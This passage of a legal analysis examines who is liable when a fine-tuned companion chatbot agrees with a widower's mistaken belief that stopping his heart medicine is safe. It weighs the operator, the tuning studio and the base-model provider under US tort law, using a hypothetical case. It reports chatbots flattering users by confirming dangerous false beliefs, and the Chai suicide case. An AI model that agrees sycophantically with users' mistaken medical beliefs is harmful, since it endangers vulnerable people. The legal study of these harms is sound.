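Such notices have had some success as a defence in defamation. Mark Walters, a radio host, sued OpenAI because ChatGPT had generated text for a journalist describing him as accused of embezzlement. Ballard Spahr (2024) reported that OpenAI had pointed to the warning in its terms of use that the model "hallucinates" facts, and to the journalist's knowledge that the text was false. The judge refused to dismiss the case in January 2024 but ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly for those reasons. The widower's position is different because he believed what he read. In a product case, the court also considers whether the warning was adequate for the danger, rather than how a reasonable reader would have understood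 the words, as in defamation.

A general notice does little to protect a user from a specific danger that the company knows about and he doesn't. "This chatbot can make mistakes" suggests occasional errors in any direction, but sycophantic errors confirm what the user already believes, and he can't guard against that by being a little more careful. An adequate warning would have to tell him that the chatbot is more likely to agree with a mistake when he is upset, and it would have to appear when he mentions his medicine, not in terms he accepted months earlier.

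Proving that a better warning would have helped is harder. Under the Florida law the judge applied in *Garcia*, claimants can't blame a warning's wording if they didn't read it or already knew the risk. The judge let the claim continue because Sewell's mother said she would have kept him off the app if she had known the dangers. The widower was already sure that stopping was safe and might have ignored a notice. Some states presume that a user would have followed an adequate warning, which leaves the company to prove otherwise.

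Warnings also don't normally excuse a design that the company could easily have made safer. American courts usually don't let a seller use its terms to avoid liability for injuries from a defective new product. They are more willing to enforce limits on negligence claims, though the results vary by state. The operator's most useful term is often a clause that sends disputes to private arbitration, which keeps the case away from a jury but doesn't defeat the claim.

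### Negligent misrepresentation

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, decided in February 2024, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable for wrong information its chatbot gave a customer. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about bereavement fares. It told him that he could buy a ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. The airline's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, didn't allow claims after travel. Air Canada refused to pay and argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument. It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and could not expect customers to check one part of the site against another. It awarded Moffatt about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

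The decision is useful against an operator that tries to blame the chatbot, but it has limited value as precedent. It came from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia and doesn't bind other courts. The chatbot in that case was also describing Air Canada's own fares, which anyone would expect the airline to get right, whereas few people think of a companion app as an authority on heart disease.

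American law has a version of this claim for physical harm. Under section 311 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of that law, a person who carelessly gives false information can be liable if someone reasonably acts on it and is injured. The widower would have to show that the operator failed to take reasonable care that its chatbot's answers were true, and that he was reasonable to rely on this one.

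The main dispute will probably be whether the user reasonably relied on the chatbot. The operator will say that no sensible adult takes a chatbot's word over a cardiologist's. But an operator that builds its product to win trust, and charges for it, will struggle to argue that its customers were foolish to trust it. *Winter* is also an obstacle here, because the court rejected negligent misrepresentation as well as strict liability. The court reasoned that a publisher has no duty to investigate other people's work, but that is much less persuasive when the company's own system wrote the answer.

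### Free speech and Section 230

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits what courts, as well as legislatures, can do about speech. In *Garcia* the defendants argued that users had a right to receive the characters' words. The judge agreed that the company could assert its users' rights, much as the Supreme Court had let a beer seller assert the rights of its young male customers. But she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. She reasoned that courts look for some expression of ideas, and that the defendants had not explained why words that a language model strings together qualify. She drew on a 2024 opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a company makes an expressive choice when it leaves a decision to such a model.

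Goldman thinks this part of the ruling is plainly wrong because speech is words strung together, and he points out that Justice Barrett was only musing in a concurrence. The free-speech organisation FIRE backed an early appeal on the question in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025). Higher courts may well side with the critics eventually, but a finding that chatbot output is speech wouldn't end the widower's claim. Doctors and lawyers pay damages for bad advice, even though advice is speech. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), the California Supreme Court rejected a radio station's free-speech defence and held it liable after its broadcast contest led teenage listeners to race each other and one of them forced a man's car off the road.

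The defence is stronger against an order restricting how a chatbot talks than against damages for a false statement. An order that forbids a chatbot to be affectionate, or to take users' side in an argument, would restrict a great deal of harmless conversation. Damages for one false statement about heart tablets leave the operator free to discuss anything it likes.

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, protects online services from being treated as the publisher of information that someone else provided, so a forum normally isn't liable for its members' posts. The protection doesn't cover information that the company is even partly responsible for creating. According to *Intellectual Property Litigation, Protection, and AI Legal Matters*, a law firm's blog, critics regard a chatbot as the author of its text, while a developer could compare it to a search engine that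 summarises what other people have written.

The comparison between a companion app and a search engine is weak. The widower supplied a mistaken belief, but the sympathy and agreement came from the chatbot, not from another user or a website. If the tuning made agreement more likely, the companies that arranged it helped create the answer. Courts have allowed some design claims to proceed even against social media companies, which do carry other people's posts. In the *Court's Ruling re Defendants' Motion to Strike* (2024), a California judge recalled allowing a negligence claim against such companies because several of its theories did not depend on third-party content.

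An operator that loses on Section 230 early in a case may also have to wait a long time to appeal. In *People of the State of CA v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (Nguyen, 2026), a federal appeals court held that Meta couldn't immediately appeal rulings denying it this protection. Such companies usually have to hand over documents and prepare for trial before they can appeal, which gives them a reason to settle.

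The two defences also conflict. To use Section 230, the operator has to say that the words were someone else's, but its best free-speech argument is that they were its own. American courts let a defendant plead inconsistent defences, though a jury may notice the inconsistency. Goldman suggests that one reason the *Garcia* defendants relied on listeners' rights was to avoid saying who the speaker was.

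### The operator in the heart tablets case

If the widower can prove causation, negligence is his strongest claim. The operator offered a warm chatbot to the public, wrote a prompt that made it gentler, and could have tested the finished app with a few hundred messages from unhappy people who were wrong about their medicine. A jury could find that skipping this test in late 2026 was careless. It is relevant that the studio did the tuning, especially if it gave the operator convincing test results. But those results couldn't have covered a prompt the studio never saw, and in the invented replay that prompt doubled the rate of dangerous agreement.

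His design-defect claim is nearly as good in a court that follows *Garcia*, and better in one respect, because the operator couldn't defend itself by saying it didn't know about the tuning. His lawyer should describe the defect as a measurable tendency to agree with false medical beliefs, propose an instruction about prescribed medicine as the alternative design, and avoid suggesting that friendliness is a fault. A court that reads *Winter* broadly could reject the claim before hearing any of this evidence. The other two claims are weaker. He may not be able to show that he would have heeded a better warning, and the operator could reasonably argue that he shouldn't have relied on a companion app for medical advice.

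Different facts about the operator could change the result. Suppose it had tested the app on medical questions, told the chatbot never to endorse stopping a prescribed drug, and shown the man a message in the conversation urging him to call his pharmacist. If the chatbot still agreed with him, and the tests had shown such replies to be very rare, he would struggle to prove carelessness or name a safer design. If the operator had instead received complaints about the same kind of answer and left the prompt unchanged, the man might recover punitive damages on top of the $400,000.

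## When the fine-tuning customer is liable

The studio's liability in the heart tablets case is harder to determine than the operator's. The studio never met the widower, it sold a model and not an app, and it meant to change only the chatbot's tone. Yet its tuning contributed more than anything else to the false answer in the invented replay. If the studio released the model in late 2026 without testing it on mistaken users, the widower has a fairly strong negligence claim against it. Product liability is less predictable, because a court would first have to decide whether the studio sold a product, and the American law on altered products developed from cases about factory machine accidents.

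### Studios, apps and volunteers

A studio that tunes a model and licenses the result is much like a manufacturer that buys a part, reworks it and sells it. If the tuned model is a product, strict liability would reach the studio as well as the operator. But if the operator already has a model and pays the studio to tune it, American courts usually treat that kind of work as a service, and a person hurt by a bad service has to prove negligence. Ramakrishnan points out in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that products liability applies only to harm from a product that someone has sold or distributed. Two studios that do identical work could therefore face different claims, depending on whether they license a tuned model or are paid to tune the operator's own.

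An app company that does its own tuning can't blame an outside studio for it. Chai, a companion app, faced this situation in 2023, after a man died by suicide following conversations with its chatbot Eliza. Chai had tuned GPT-J, an open model from EleutherAI. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, Chai's co-founder Thomas Rianlan said it would be wrong to blame EleutherAI's model, since "all the optimisation towards being more emotional, fun and engaging" was Chai's own work. In an American lawsuit, a claimant could normally use such a statement as evidence against the company. It would show who did the tuning, but not that the tuning was careless or that it caused the death.

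Volunteers also tune open models and post the results online for free. Strict product liability applies to people in the business of selling or distributing products, so a hobbyist would usually escape it but could still be liable for negligence. Under section 388 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a person who supplies something, even as a gift, can be liable for failing to warn of a danger they know or have reason to know about. A court would have to extend that rule from physical objects to model weights, and many judges would hesitate to do so against someone who earned nothing.

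A volunteer who writes "warm persona, accuracy not tested, don't use for health questions" on a model's download page has probably given enough warning. A company that then builds a paid companion app on the model has little basis for complaining that the volunteer didn't test its accuracy. An injured user also has a practical reason to sue the company, because the volunteer may be anonymous, abroad or unable to pay.

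### Whether a change of tone is a substantial alteration

Under section 402A of the same *Restatement*, a seller is strictly liable only if the product reaches the user "without substantial change in the condition in which it is sold". The rule mainly protects the original maker when somebody else has made the product dangerous. Under some state statutes, a seller's liability also depends on whether it altered the product. Texas, for example, generally protects a seller that didn't manufacture the product, unless the seller altered it and the alteration caused the harm. A studio that licensed its tuned model there could lose that protection if the tuning caused the harm.

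In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), New York's highest court held that a machine's maker was not liable for a design its customer had altered, even though the maker could have foreseen the change. The customer, a factory, had bought a plastic-moulding machine with a safety gate that kept workers' hands away from the moulds. The factory cut a hole in the gate so that it could mould beads onto a cord, and a 17-year-old worker's hand went through the hole. Courts in many other states would still hold the maker responsible for a foreseeable alteration.

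The studio would argue that it changed only the model's style, and it could show that the model scored as well as before on general knowledge and refused as many harmful requests. But the factory in *Robinson* had also left nearly all of its machine unchanged, and the court focused on what the hole did to the gate. The comparable question for a chatbot is how much the tuning changed its behavior in the situation that hurt the user. In the invented replay, the original model agreed with the widower in 3 runs out of 100 and the tuned model in 41. A court could reasonably call that change substantial. If the original had agreed in 30 runs, the rise to 41 would look like a modest worsening of an existing fault, and the studio would have a good argument that it had altered nothing important.

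The studio's innocent purpose is not a defense, because the rule concerns the product's condition and not the reason for changing it. In a state that follows the foreseeability approach, the provider may still be liable too. Providers advertise fine-tuning as a way to give a chatbot a persona, so they would have difficulty arguing that a warmer tone was unforeseeable. The provider's liability wouldn't release the studio, because both companies can be liable for the same injury.

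The tendency to agree was already in the weights when the studio licensed the tuned model. If that tendency is a defect, the studio distributed a defective product whether or not its own change was "substantial". The studio has a better argument that the operator altered the model afterwards, since the operator's gentle prompt raised the agreement rate from 20 runs in 100 to 41. But even this argument is doubtful, because every companion app has a system prompt, and a studio that sells warm personalities should expect the prompt to ask for warmth.

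### Tuning without testing

The studio had no contract with the widower, but American negligence law hasn't required one for over a century. In *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916), a car collapsed because of a defective wooden wheel. Buick had bought the wheel from another company and sold the car to a dealer, who sold it to MacPherson. New York's highest court held that Buick still owed him a duty of care, and that it should have inspected the wheel before selling the car. A studio that builds on another company's model is in a similar position, except that it has also changed the model by fine-tuning it.

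The studio's liability also depends on what it should have known. American courts hold a manufacturer to the knowledge of an expert in its field. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), an asbestos case, a federal appeals court added that a manufacturer must keep up with scientific discoveries about its product. A small studio is not exempt, though a judge may consider how much three people can realistically read.

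The studio's excuse has weakened in stages. The 2023 findings on harmless training data were only a general warning about fine-tuning. OpenAI's May 2025 account was more specific, but it concerned reinforcement learning, so a studio that trained on example answers might have thought itself safe. The July 2025 preprint by Ibrahim and colleagues covered that method too. A court might still have forgiven a small company for missing a preprint, but it is much less likely to forgive one for missing an April 2026 article in *Nature* about the exact service it sells.

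The *Nature* article gives the studio a reason to check whether its model is dangerous, though it doesn't prove that any particular studio's model is. That reason holds however the dispute over why accuracy falls is resolved.

A studio that tuned its model in 2024 isn't necessarily safe from liability either. If it is still signing licences in December 2026, a court can judge each new licence by what the studio should know when it signs. Many American courts also recognise a duty to warn after a sale when the seller learns of a serious danger and can reach the people at risk. A studio usually has a short list of licensees and their email addresses, so it would struggle to argue that warning them was impractical.

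The widower must also prove that the failure to test caused his injury. Ramakrishnan calls this requirement "tortious-aspect causation" and discusses Gabriel Weil's argument that it could defeat many claims against AI developers. A claimant may be able to show that a developer should have tested more, but not be able to show that another test would have found the fault or changed the release. Weil therefore concludes that developers should be strictly liable. Ramakrishnan replies that courts already relax the requirement when it would otherwise defeat a whole class of reasonable claims. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), for example, a woman developed a fatal lung disease after taking twice the maximum dose of a drug. The appeals court held that if an act is negligent because it raises the risk of a certain kind of accident, and that kind of accident follows, a jury may infer that the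 negligence caused it.

Weil's objection is serious for a rare fault in a general model, but it has less force here. With a plain prompt, the studio's model agreed with the widower in 20 of 100 runs. Suppose it agrees about as often with other people who want to stop a necessary medicine. If the studio had tested it with 20 such messages, it would have seen four dangerous replies on average, with a 99% chance of seeing at least one. Saying that it would have released the model anyway would help the studio little, because ignoring those results would also have been careless.

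The studio's best defence is probably the operator's conduct. If the studio had tuned the model for video game characters and its licence prohibited companion apps, it could argue that it had no reason to test for grieving users. A studio that advertises a companion personality can't argue this, because lonely and unhappy people are the obvious customers. If the studio had told the operator that the model often agreed with dangerous medical beliefs, and the operator had launched it unchanged, a jury would probably put most of the blame on the operator. Some courts might find that the operator's decision broke the chain of causation. A standard clause saying that outputs may be inaccurate wouldn't have the same effect, because it gives the operator nothing to act on.

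### California's rule against blaming the AI

In California, a studio also can't escape liability by arguing that it never taught the chatbot to flatter anyone and that the model developed the habit by itself. Since January 2026, the California Legislature's *Civil Code section 1714.46* has barred defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI from using the defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Lawyers usually call the rule AB 316, after the bill that created it. The original version, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), covered only those who had "developed or used" AI. Legislators added "modified" before passing it, so a fine-tuning customer can't avoid the rule by arguing that it neither developed nor used the AI. The rule also covers volunteers who modify a model.

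The statute doesn't create a new claim or reverse the burden of proof. A defendant may still use any other defence, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people or companies. The studio could still offer a replay test showing that the original model was just as bad, argue that the operator's prompt caused the trouble, or blame the provider for failing to warn it. But it can't ask the jury to assign part of the fault to the chatbot.

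Cases will be difficult when a studio says that nobody could have predicted the change. That sounds much like blaming the AI's autonomy, but it is also an argument about foreseeability, which the statute allows. The studio's lawyer would probably have to present it as evidence about the state of research when the studio released the model. A studio that releases a model after April 2026 has less such evidence to offer. A group of the bill's supporters wrote in a letter published by the University of San Diego (2025) that the bill merely clarified what even its opponents agreed the law should be. That is probably true of its effect on a studio, which would have struggled to persuade a court to blame the software even without the bill.

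### Proposals for new rules

Most proposals for changing the law first set out when a modifier becomes responsible for a modified model. Warmth tuning is a hard case because it is routine and providers expect it, yet it can greatly increase a specific danger.

Zhang (2026), in *Liability for Third-Party Fine-Tuning*, argues that fine-tuning is "capability reconfiguration", because it changes a model's behavior, its risks and the uses it suits, and that the law is wrong to treat it as a way of using the model. Zhang would therefore hold whoever controls the change responsible for it. The tuner would owe a duty of care from the choice of data through to deployment, and separate duties concerning the data. Courts would judge objectively whether the tuner should have foreseen new capabilities. The tuner would also have to disclose risks and keep records. The record-keeping duty would particularly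 help the widower, who needs the tuned weights for a replay test.

The best objection is that no single company controls the whole process. A duty that covers every stage would make the studio responsible for things it can't observe, such as the details of hosted training and the users' conversations. The data duties also might not cover this case, since every answer in the studio's file was accurate.

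The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* is a model bill from July 2026 that any state could adopt. It would make the developer of a powerful general model its legal manufacturer, unless another party had substantially altered the model. To use this exception, the developer would have to prove that the alteration changed the model's capabilities, behavior or risks in a way the developer couldn't reasonably have foreseen, and that it was the proximate cause of the harm. "Routine fine-tuning" would not count as a substantial alteration.

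Under this bill, the provider in the heart tablets case would almost certainly remain the manufacturer. The studio would be a distributor, because the bill's definition includes a company that fine-tunes a model for resale, and it would be jointly liable to the extent that its conduct was a proximate cause of the harm. The widower could collect from the provider, which could then recover a share from the studio. In dividing the loss, a court would consider how much each company had contributed to the harm and to the defect, what it knew about the model, and how close its actions were to the injury. It could also consider whether anyone had retested the model after the fine-tuning.

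The problem with the definition is that it depends on what the provider could foresee. As researchers publish more side effects of fine-tuning, fewer will be unforeseeable, so fewer changes will count as substantial. Before anyone had studied warmth tuning, a provider might have persuaded a court that the studio's change was a substantial alteration. Now that researchers have described the danger in *Nature*, the provider would probably fail, even though ignoring the danger is now more careless of the studio. Joint liability reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because a provider that pays the widower may find that the studio has no money to reimburse it.

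The U.S. Congress' *AI LEAD Act* (2025), a bill that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September, is less clear about the studio. It would treat AI systems as products and let injured people bring a federal claim against a "developer", meaning anyone who designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies such a system. Its definition of design includes fine-tuning, the choice of training data and even unexpected behavior. On that reading, the studio is a developer and would be responsible for its tuning.

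However, a substantial modification under the bill is one that the original developer neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated, and that changes the product's purpose, function, design or use. Warmth tuning through a service that offers persona tuning would not qualify. A studio could therefore argue that it is only a "deployer", the bill's term for a company that uses or operates the system. A court would then have to dismiss the studio from the case on request, provided the original developer was a party and able to pay. The widower would be suing the provider over a fault the studio introduced. The wide definition of design is the better guide to the sponsors' intent, but a bill meant to make liability predictable shouldn't leave the studio's status unclear.

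Critics of the AI LEAD Act have concentrated on the fact that it would apply to any lawsuit filed after it became law, even if the harm happened earlier. The National Law Review notes that this raises concerns about fairness and due process. The bill may never become law. WTFVote's *AI LEAD Act*, which tracks the bill, shows no vote since the Senate sent it to the Judiciary Committee. Unless it passes, it will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027, and Durbin is retiring, so Hawley or another member would have to reintroduce it. A newer draft, Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act, concerns harm caused by AI agents. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that it would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, which may not help a user who acted on a chatbot's advice.

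Williams and colleagues consider preventing harm by regulating companies in advance, mainly in the EU and the UK. They suggest that direct rules should apply to a developer who modifies an already regulated model only if the developer knowingly makes a significant change to its safeguards or has another reason to believe the risk may have become unacceptable. That developer would have to register and show that the changes were safe or that it had dealt with the risk. They limit the rules this way because thousands of developers modify models, many of them small, and heavy rules could drive them out of business or lead them to ignore the law.

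The studio would probably fall outside such a scheme. It left the safeguards alone, and Williams and colleagues are more concerned with dangers such as weapons and cyberattacks than with bad advice to one user. European law has its own test for when a modifier takes on a provider's duties. The voluntary guidance that Williams and colleagues propose would be more useful here. Under it, companies would assess any change they suspect has increased risk, and release the model only if they can reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Regulators could not enforce the guidance, but a court could treat it as evidence of what a reasonable studio does.

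Williams and colleagues would rather start with rules for providers, because there are fewer providers than customers and they have more money. These rules could require a provider to consider how customers might modify its model, tell them which changes are risky, and monitor or restrict the tuning it hosts. For warmth tuning, the provider might offer a standard test of the model before and after each job. But a cautious provider might respond by banning useful modifications or keeping customers' data for longer than it should. Many of these measures would also be impractical for open-weight models, so a studio could avoid them by downloading one and tuning it on its own computers.

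## When the base-model provider is liable

The base-model provider is usually the richest of the three companies and the hardest to hold liable. American product law generally protects a company that supplies a sound part to somebody who builds a dangerous product with it. In the heart tablets case, a provider that had only published its weights would probably escape liability. A provider that ran the studio's tuning job would be at greater risk, chiefly from a claim that it knew warmth tuning could make models less accurate and didn't tell its customers.

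### The component-part rule

Section 5 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, a newer companion to the *Restatement (Second)*, covers injuries from a finished product that contains another company's part. The supplier of the part is liable in two situations:

1. The part was defective in itself, and that defect caused the harm.
2. The supplier substantially participated in integrating the part into the product's design, the integration made the product defective, and that defect caused the harm.

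Fischer (2002) cites raw coffee beans contaminated with arsenic, an example from the older *Restatement*, as a part that is defective in itself. The bean supplier would be liable for the poisoning, no matter who roasted and sold the coffee.

A supplier's participation is harder to judge. The Supreme Court of Tennessee's *McArthur Davis v. Komatsu America Industries Corporation, et al* (2001) concerned a factory that made microwave ovens. Komatsu had supplied six metal presses, each with an infrared beam that stopped the line if anything crossed it. Another company had designed the line's layout to the factory's specifications, and a robot stood where it would constantly break one press's beam, so that beam had to stay off. A worker named Davis reached into that press to remove a scrap of metal. A colleague restarted the line, and the press crushed Davis's hand.

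A federal trial court ruled for Komatsu. On appeal, the federal judges asked Tennessee's highest court whether state law recognised a component-part defence, and it answered by adopting section 5 and its official comments. Under those comments, a supplier participates substantially if, for example, it designs a part specially for the finished product or has a large role in choosing which part the buyer uses. Building a part to the buyer's specifications isn't enough, and neither is providing technical services or advice about it. The usual reason for the rule is that a supplier would otherwise need an expert in every customer's line of business.

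The Supreme Court of Tennessee found that every court to consider the component parts doctrine had adopted it. The notes to California's standard jury instruction, *CACI No. 1208. Component Parts Rule*, quote the same test for participation.

### Google's role in *Garcia*

Character.ai's founders had worked at Google on LaMDA, a language model that Google declined to release to the public, citing its safety and fairness policies. They left in 2021 to start the company. Megan Garcia alleged that the model behind Character.ai was "invented and initially built at Google" and that Google later supplied the processors to run it. Google replied that the complaint did not identify any proprietary Google component in the app or any substantial help from Google in adding one.

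Judge Conway of the Middle District of Florida allowed Garcia's claim that Google had supplied a component to continue because Garcia alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app's development. Google would not have supplied a component if Character.ai had only used technology like LaMDA's, which Google had made public. The judge based her finding of substantial participation on Google's cloud services, without which, Garcia said, there would have been no product.

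The judge's reasoning about cloud services is weak. A chatbot can't run without processors or electricity, but supplying them doesn't determine how it talks to a child. An earlier court had found that a company that designed car seats with the carmaker Saturn was not a substantial participant, and the judge contrasted Google with that company. Yet designing a seat with a carmaker seems closer to integration than renting out computers does. The case settled before anyone could test Garcia's allegations about Google.

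Garcia also accused Google of aiding and abetting Character Technologies. This claim requires that someone else committed a wrong, and that the defendant actually knew of it and substantially assisted it. It isn't enough that the defendant should have known, or that it provided a routine business service. The judge let this claim continue too, because Garcia alleged that internal reports at Google had identified dangers in LaMDA. If they had, a jury could infer that Google knew Character Technologies was distributing a defective product.

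On the question of assistance, the judge distinguished the case from a 2023 Supreme Court decision in favor of Twitter. The terrorist group ISIS had used Twitter services that were available to anyone, whereas Google had allegedly tailored its services to one customer.

Few providers will know as much about a customer's model as Google allegedly knew about LaMDA. The provider in the heart tablets case couldn't tell that the studio's model was dangerous just from research showing that warmth tuning tends to cause errors. The case against the provider would be stronger with evidence that it had tested the tuned model, seen it agree with dangerous medical beliefs in 20 of 100 runs, and kept serving it. Even then, a self-service tool that any paying customer can use looks more like Twitter's service than like the service Google allegedly gave Character Technologies.

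### Hosted fine-tuning

The base model in the heart tablets case doesn't look defective. With the operator's prompt, it agreed with the widower in only 3 of 100 runs. If it had agreed in 30, his lawyer could argue that the provider had supplied an already dangerous part and the studio had only made it worse.

His lawyer could still argue that the base model has a hidden weakness, because ordinary training on kind and accurate answers can make it unreliable. Steel that turns brittle when a buyer welds it in the usual way is arguably defective before the welding. The provider would reply that many states require the claimant to identify a safer design, and nobody has shown how to build a base model that reliably stays accurate through warmth tuning. The effect varied widely between models in the *Nature* study, so some may withstand the tuning better than others. But an expert would have to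 explain why, and show that the provider could have built its own model like the more resistant ones.

The widower's best product liability argument is probably that the provider supplied the tuned model, not just the base model. The provider's software adjusted the weights, and its computers store the result and generate every reply. The model was therefore already warm when it reached the operator, and it agreed with the widower in 20 of 100 runs even with a plain prompt.

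The provider would answer that it built what the customer ordered. *The Buck Stops Here*, an article in the *Florida Bar Journal*, describes a similar case, *Zaza v. Marquess & Nell* (1996). A sheet-metal company made a tank to a buyer's specifications, with holes for safety devices that nobody installed. New Jersey's highest court held that the metal company didn't have to attach the devices or warn the people who used the finished system.

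That protection has limits. According to the article, courts have traditionally held a supplier liable if it follows a buyer's design that it knows to be unreasonably dangerous. An order to train a model on 1,600 kind and accurate conversations doesn't look dangerous, but it might to a provider that had seen similar jobs go wrong, so the widower's lawyer should ask for the provider's internal research on the subject.

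Whether the provider also participated in the app's design depends largely on how much its staff helped. A self-service page that tunes a model on whatever file the studio uploads, whether for a companion or a program that sorts invoices, is close to the technical services that the comments to section 5 exclude. But if the provider's engineers recommended the base model, edited the sample answers and repeated the training until the character sounded affectionate enough, they helped design the product, and the provider would have difficulty arguing that it was only a supplier.

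Default settings, such as an undisclosed learning rate, are a harder case because they give the provider some control over the result. A court probably wouldn't treat a setting used for every customer as participation in one companion app.

### Open weights and the generic-drug analogy

With open weights, the provider usually can't be a substantial participant because it never hears from the studio. The widower would then have to show that the downloaded model was itself defective. Free release is another obstacle, because product liability almost certainly doesn't apply if the provider had no commercial motive, though the provider can still be liable for negligence. Ramakrishnan considers it arguable that giving away weights to attract business for other products counts as commercial distribution.

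*Garcia* does not support the claim that open weights are public technology and therefore not a component, though the provider might also cite it for that. The judge was discussing the possibility that Character.ai had used technology similar to LaMDA's. A studio that downloads weights is using the provider's actual model, which is still a component even if the provider gives it away.

On this point the judge relied on *Levine v. Wyeth* (2010), a Florida case about generic drugs, which are copies that other companies sell once a brand-name drug loses patent protection. The claimant argued that the brand-name companies had supplied the generic makers with a component, the text on the drug's label. The court disagreed, because the generic makers had simply used the same label. Most American courts refuse to hold a brand-name company liable for a generic pill that it neither made nor sold.

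A base-model provider would like to be in the same position, as an inventor blamed for somebody else's product, but the studio's model is an altered copy of the provider's weights, whereas a generic company makes its own pills. The analogy better fits a company that published a training method which a rival used to build a model from scratch. It fits hosted tuning particularly badly, because the provider is paid for the tuning, while a brand-name company earns nothing from the generic pill.

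A claimant could use the minority rule instead. In *T.H. v. Novartis* (2017), the California Supreme Court held that a brand-name company could be liable for a careless warning label even though the patient had taken the generic version. Like the brand-name company, the provider writes instructions that downstream companies rely on. However, federal law generally makes generic companies copy the brand's warnings, so only the brand-name company can improve them. The studio is free to run its own tests and write its own warnings, so there is less need to hold the provider responsible.

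### Warning customers about a known side effect

The duty of care in *Garcia* depended partly on whether the defendants could control the risk they had created. A provider that hosts the model has that control because it can refuse a tuning job, change the tuning process or stop serving the model. A provider of open weights controls only whether to release them and what it writes in the documentation.

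It is unsettled how far this duty covers changes made by customers. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer that gives a university a copy of its model's weights. The university carelessly tunes the model to diagnose rare diseases, and a patient is misdiagnosed. Ramakrishnan doubts that any court would hold the developer liable unless the developer had some reason to expect carelessness. But Ramakrishnan rejects the view, apparently held by some in the industry, that developers should never be liable for foreseeable modifications.

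Warmth tuning differs from the university example because the customer can cause the harm without doing anything unusual. A studio can follow the provider's instructions, use only accurate examples and still end up with a less truthful model. The studio should have tested that model, but the provider had reason to expect the problem even with a fairly conscientious customer.

Hacker and Holweg are more protective of providers. In their view, a provider generally isn't liable for risks that arise solely from how a customer uses the model, unless the provider fails to give adequate instructions or warn of known limitations. That exception could cover much of the dispute over warmth tuning. They want the provider to test the base model in general conditions and the customer to test the adapted model for its intended use.

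Ramakrishnan could therefore agree with Hacker and Holweg that a provider should warn its customers, but they differ more over the tuning itself. If the base model passes its tests, Hacker and Holweg would usually attribute the fault to the customer. Ramakrishnan's approach would let the widower question everything the provider did, including whether it should have checked the tuned model. This approach better suits hosted tuning, where the provider runs the tuning that makes the model less honest.

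An adequate warning would be short and specific. On the page where customers upload their examples, the provider could say that training for a warmer tone has made models less accurate, especially with users who are sad or mistaken, and link to a suitable test. "Evaluate your model before release" is good advice but an inadequate warning, because it leaves out the danger and a studio could follow it by running general-ability tests that miss the problem.

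A hosted provider could also run the test itself. The full before-and-after comparison takes 3,000 answers. If each answer is about 200 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) and tokens cost the provider $15 per million, the answers would cost $9, and automated marking might double that to $18. For 10,000 tuning jobs a year, the bill would be $180,000, less than half the widower's loss. A standard test wouldn't include the operator's prompt, but it would have a good chance of catching a model as agreeable as this studio's.

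Ramakrishnan gives failure to monitor fine-tuning as an example of possible negligence, but the concern there is deliberate misuse of the model. Inspecting customers' files would do less good here, because the examples in them are harmless.

Like the studio, a hosted provider may also have to warn its customers later if it learns of a serious danger, because it still runs their tuned models and can easily contact them.

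### The skilled-buyer defence

The provider's best defense is that a professional studio didn't need the warning. American courts often excuse a supplier from warning an expert buyer about a danger, particularly if the buyer will alter the product before it reaches the public.

*The Buck Stops Here* gives a Florida example, *Shell Oil Co. v. Harrison* (1982). Shell sold a toxic chemical in bulk to Kerr-McGee, which mixed it with other ingredients and sold it in one-gallon jugs. One jug broke in a garage and exposed the claimants to vapors. The court held that Shell had no duty to warn the people who bought the jugs. In a later case, a federal court in Alabama ruled for a company that sold silicone to breast-implant makers, because the makers were much better placed to judge the risks of an implant.

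These cases make it very unlikely that the provider had to warn the widower himself, but they are less helpful on whether it had to warn the studio. Shell had put warnings on its own containers, so Kerr-McGee knew what it was buying. The implant makers were large companies with their own expertise. Hosted tuning, however, is open to very small firms, comes with instructions for beginners and accepts a file of ten examples, so a provider can't assume that every customer is an expert.

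As an exception to this defence, a supplier may have to warn a buyer who is plainly unaware of the danger or knows much less about it than the supplier does. Suppose a provider discovered in 2024 that warm models were agreeing with false medical beliefs and told no one. Its customers had little chance of finding out, so the exception should apply. By late 2026, a studio that sells warm personalities should know about the *Nature* study, so the provider can reasonably say that a warning would have added nothing.

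The provider may still know more about its own model. If internal tests showed that warmth tuning raised this model's error rate by 25 points, customers who relied on the published average of about 7 points would underestimate the risk. The widower's lawyer would need those test results to answer the skilled-buyer defence.

He must also prove that the warning would have made a difference. The provider will argue that a studio that ignored an article in *Nature* would also have ignored a notice, but a notice shown at upload is harder to miss. The studio's staff may be the best witnesses, and they have a reason to help him because blaming the provider could reduce the studio's share of the loss.

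### The policy case for and against liability

A provider is well placed to prevent this kind of harm because it can protect the users of thousands of tuned models with one change to its service. It can also compare the results of many fine-tuning jobs, while each customer sees only its own. And it can afford to compensate people. If the operator has closed down and the studio has three employees and no insurance, the widower may have nobody else to collect from.

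Courts have generally not accepted that last point as a reason for liability. One judge, quoted by the Supreme Court of Tennessee, objected to giving claimants "an additional pocket to look to for recovery". *The Buck Stops Here* adds that an insolvent manufacturer is a risk in most product cases. The objection is fair when the supplier did nothing wrong, but it is weak if the provider knew of the danger and kept quiet.

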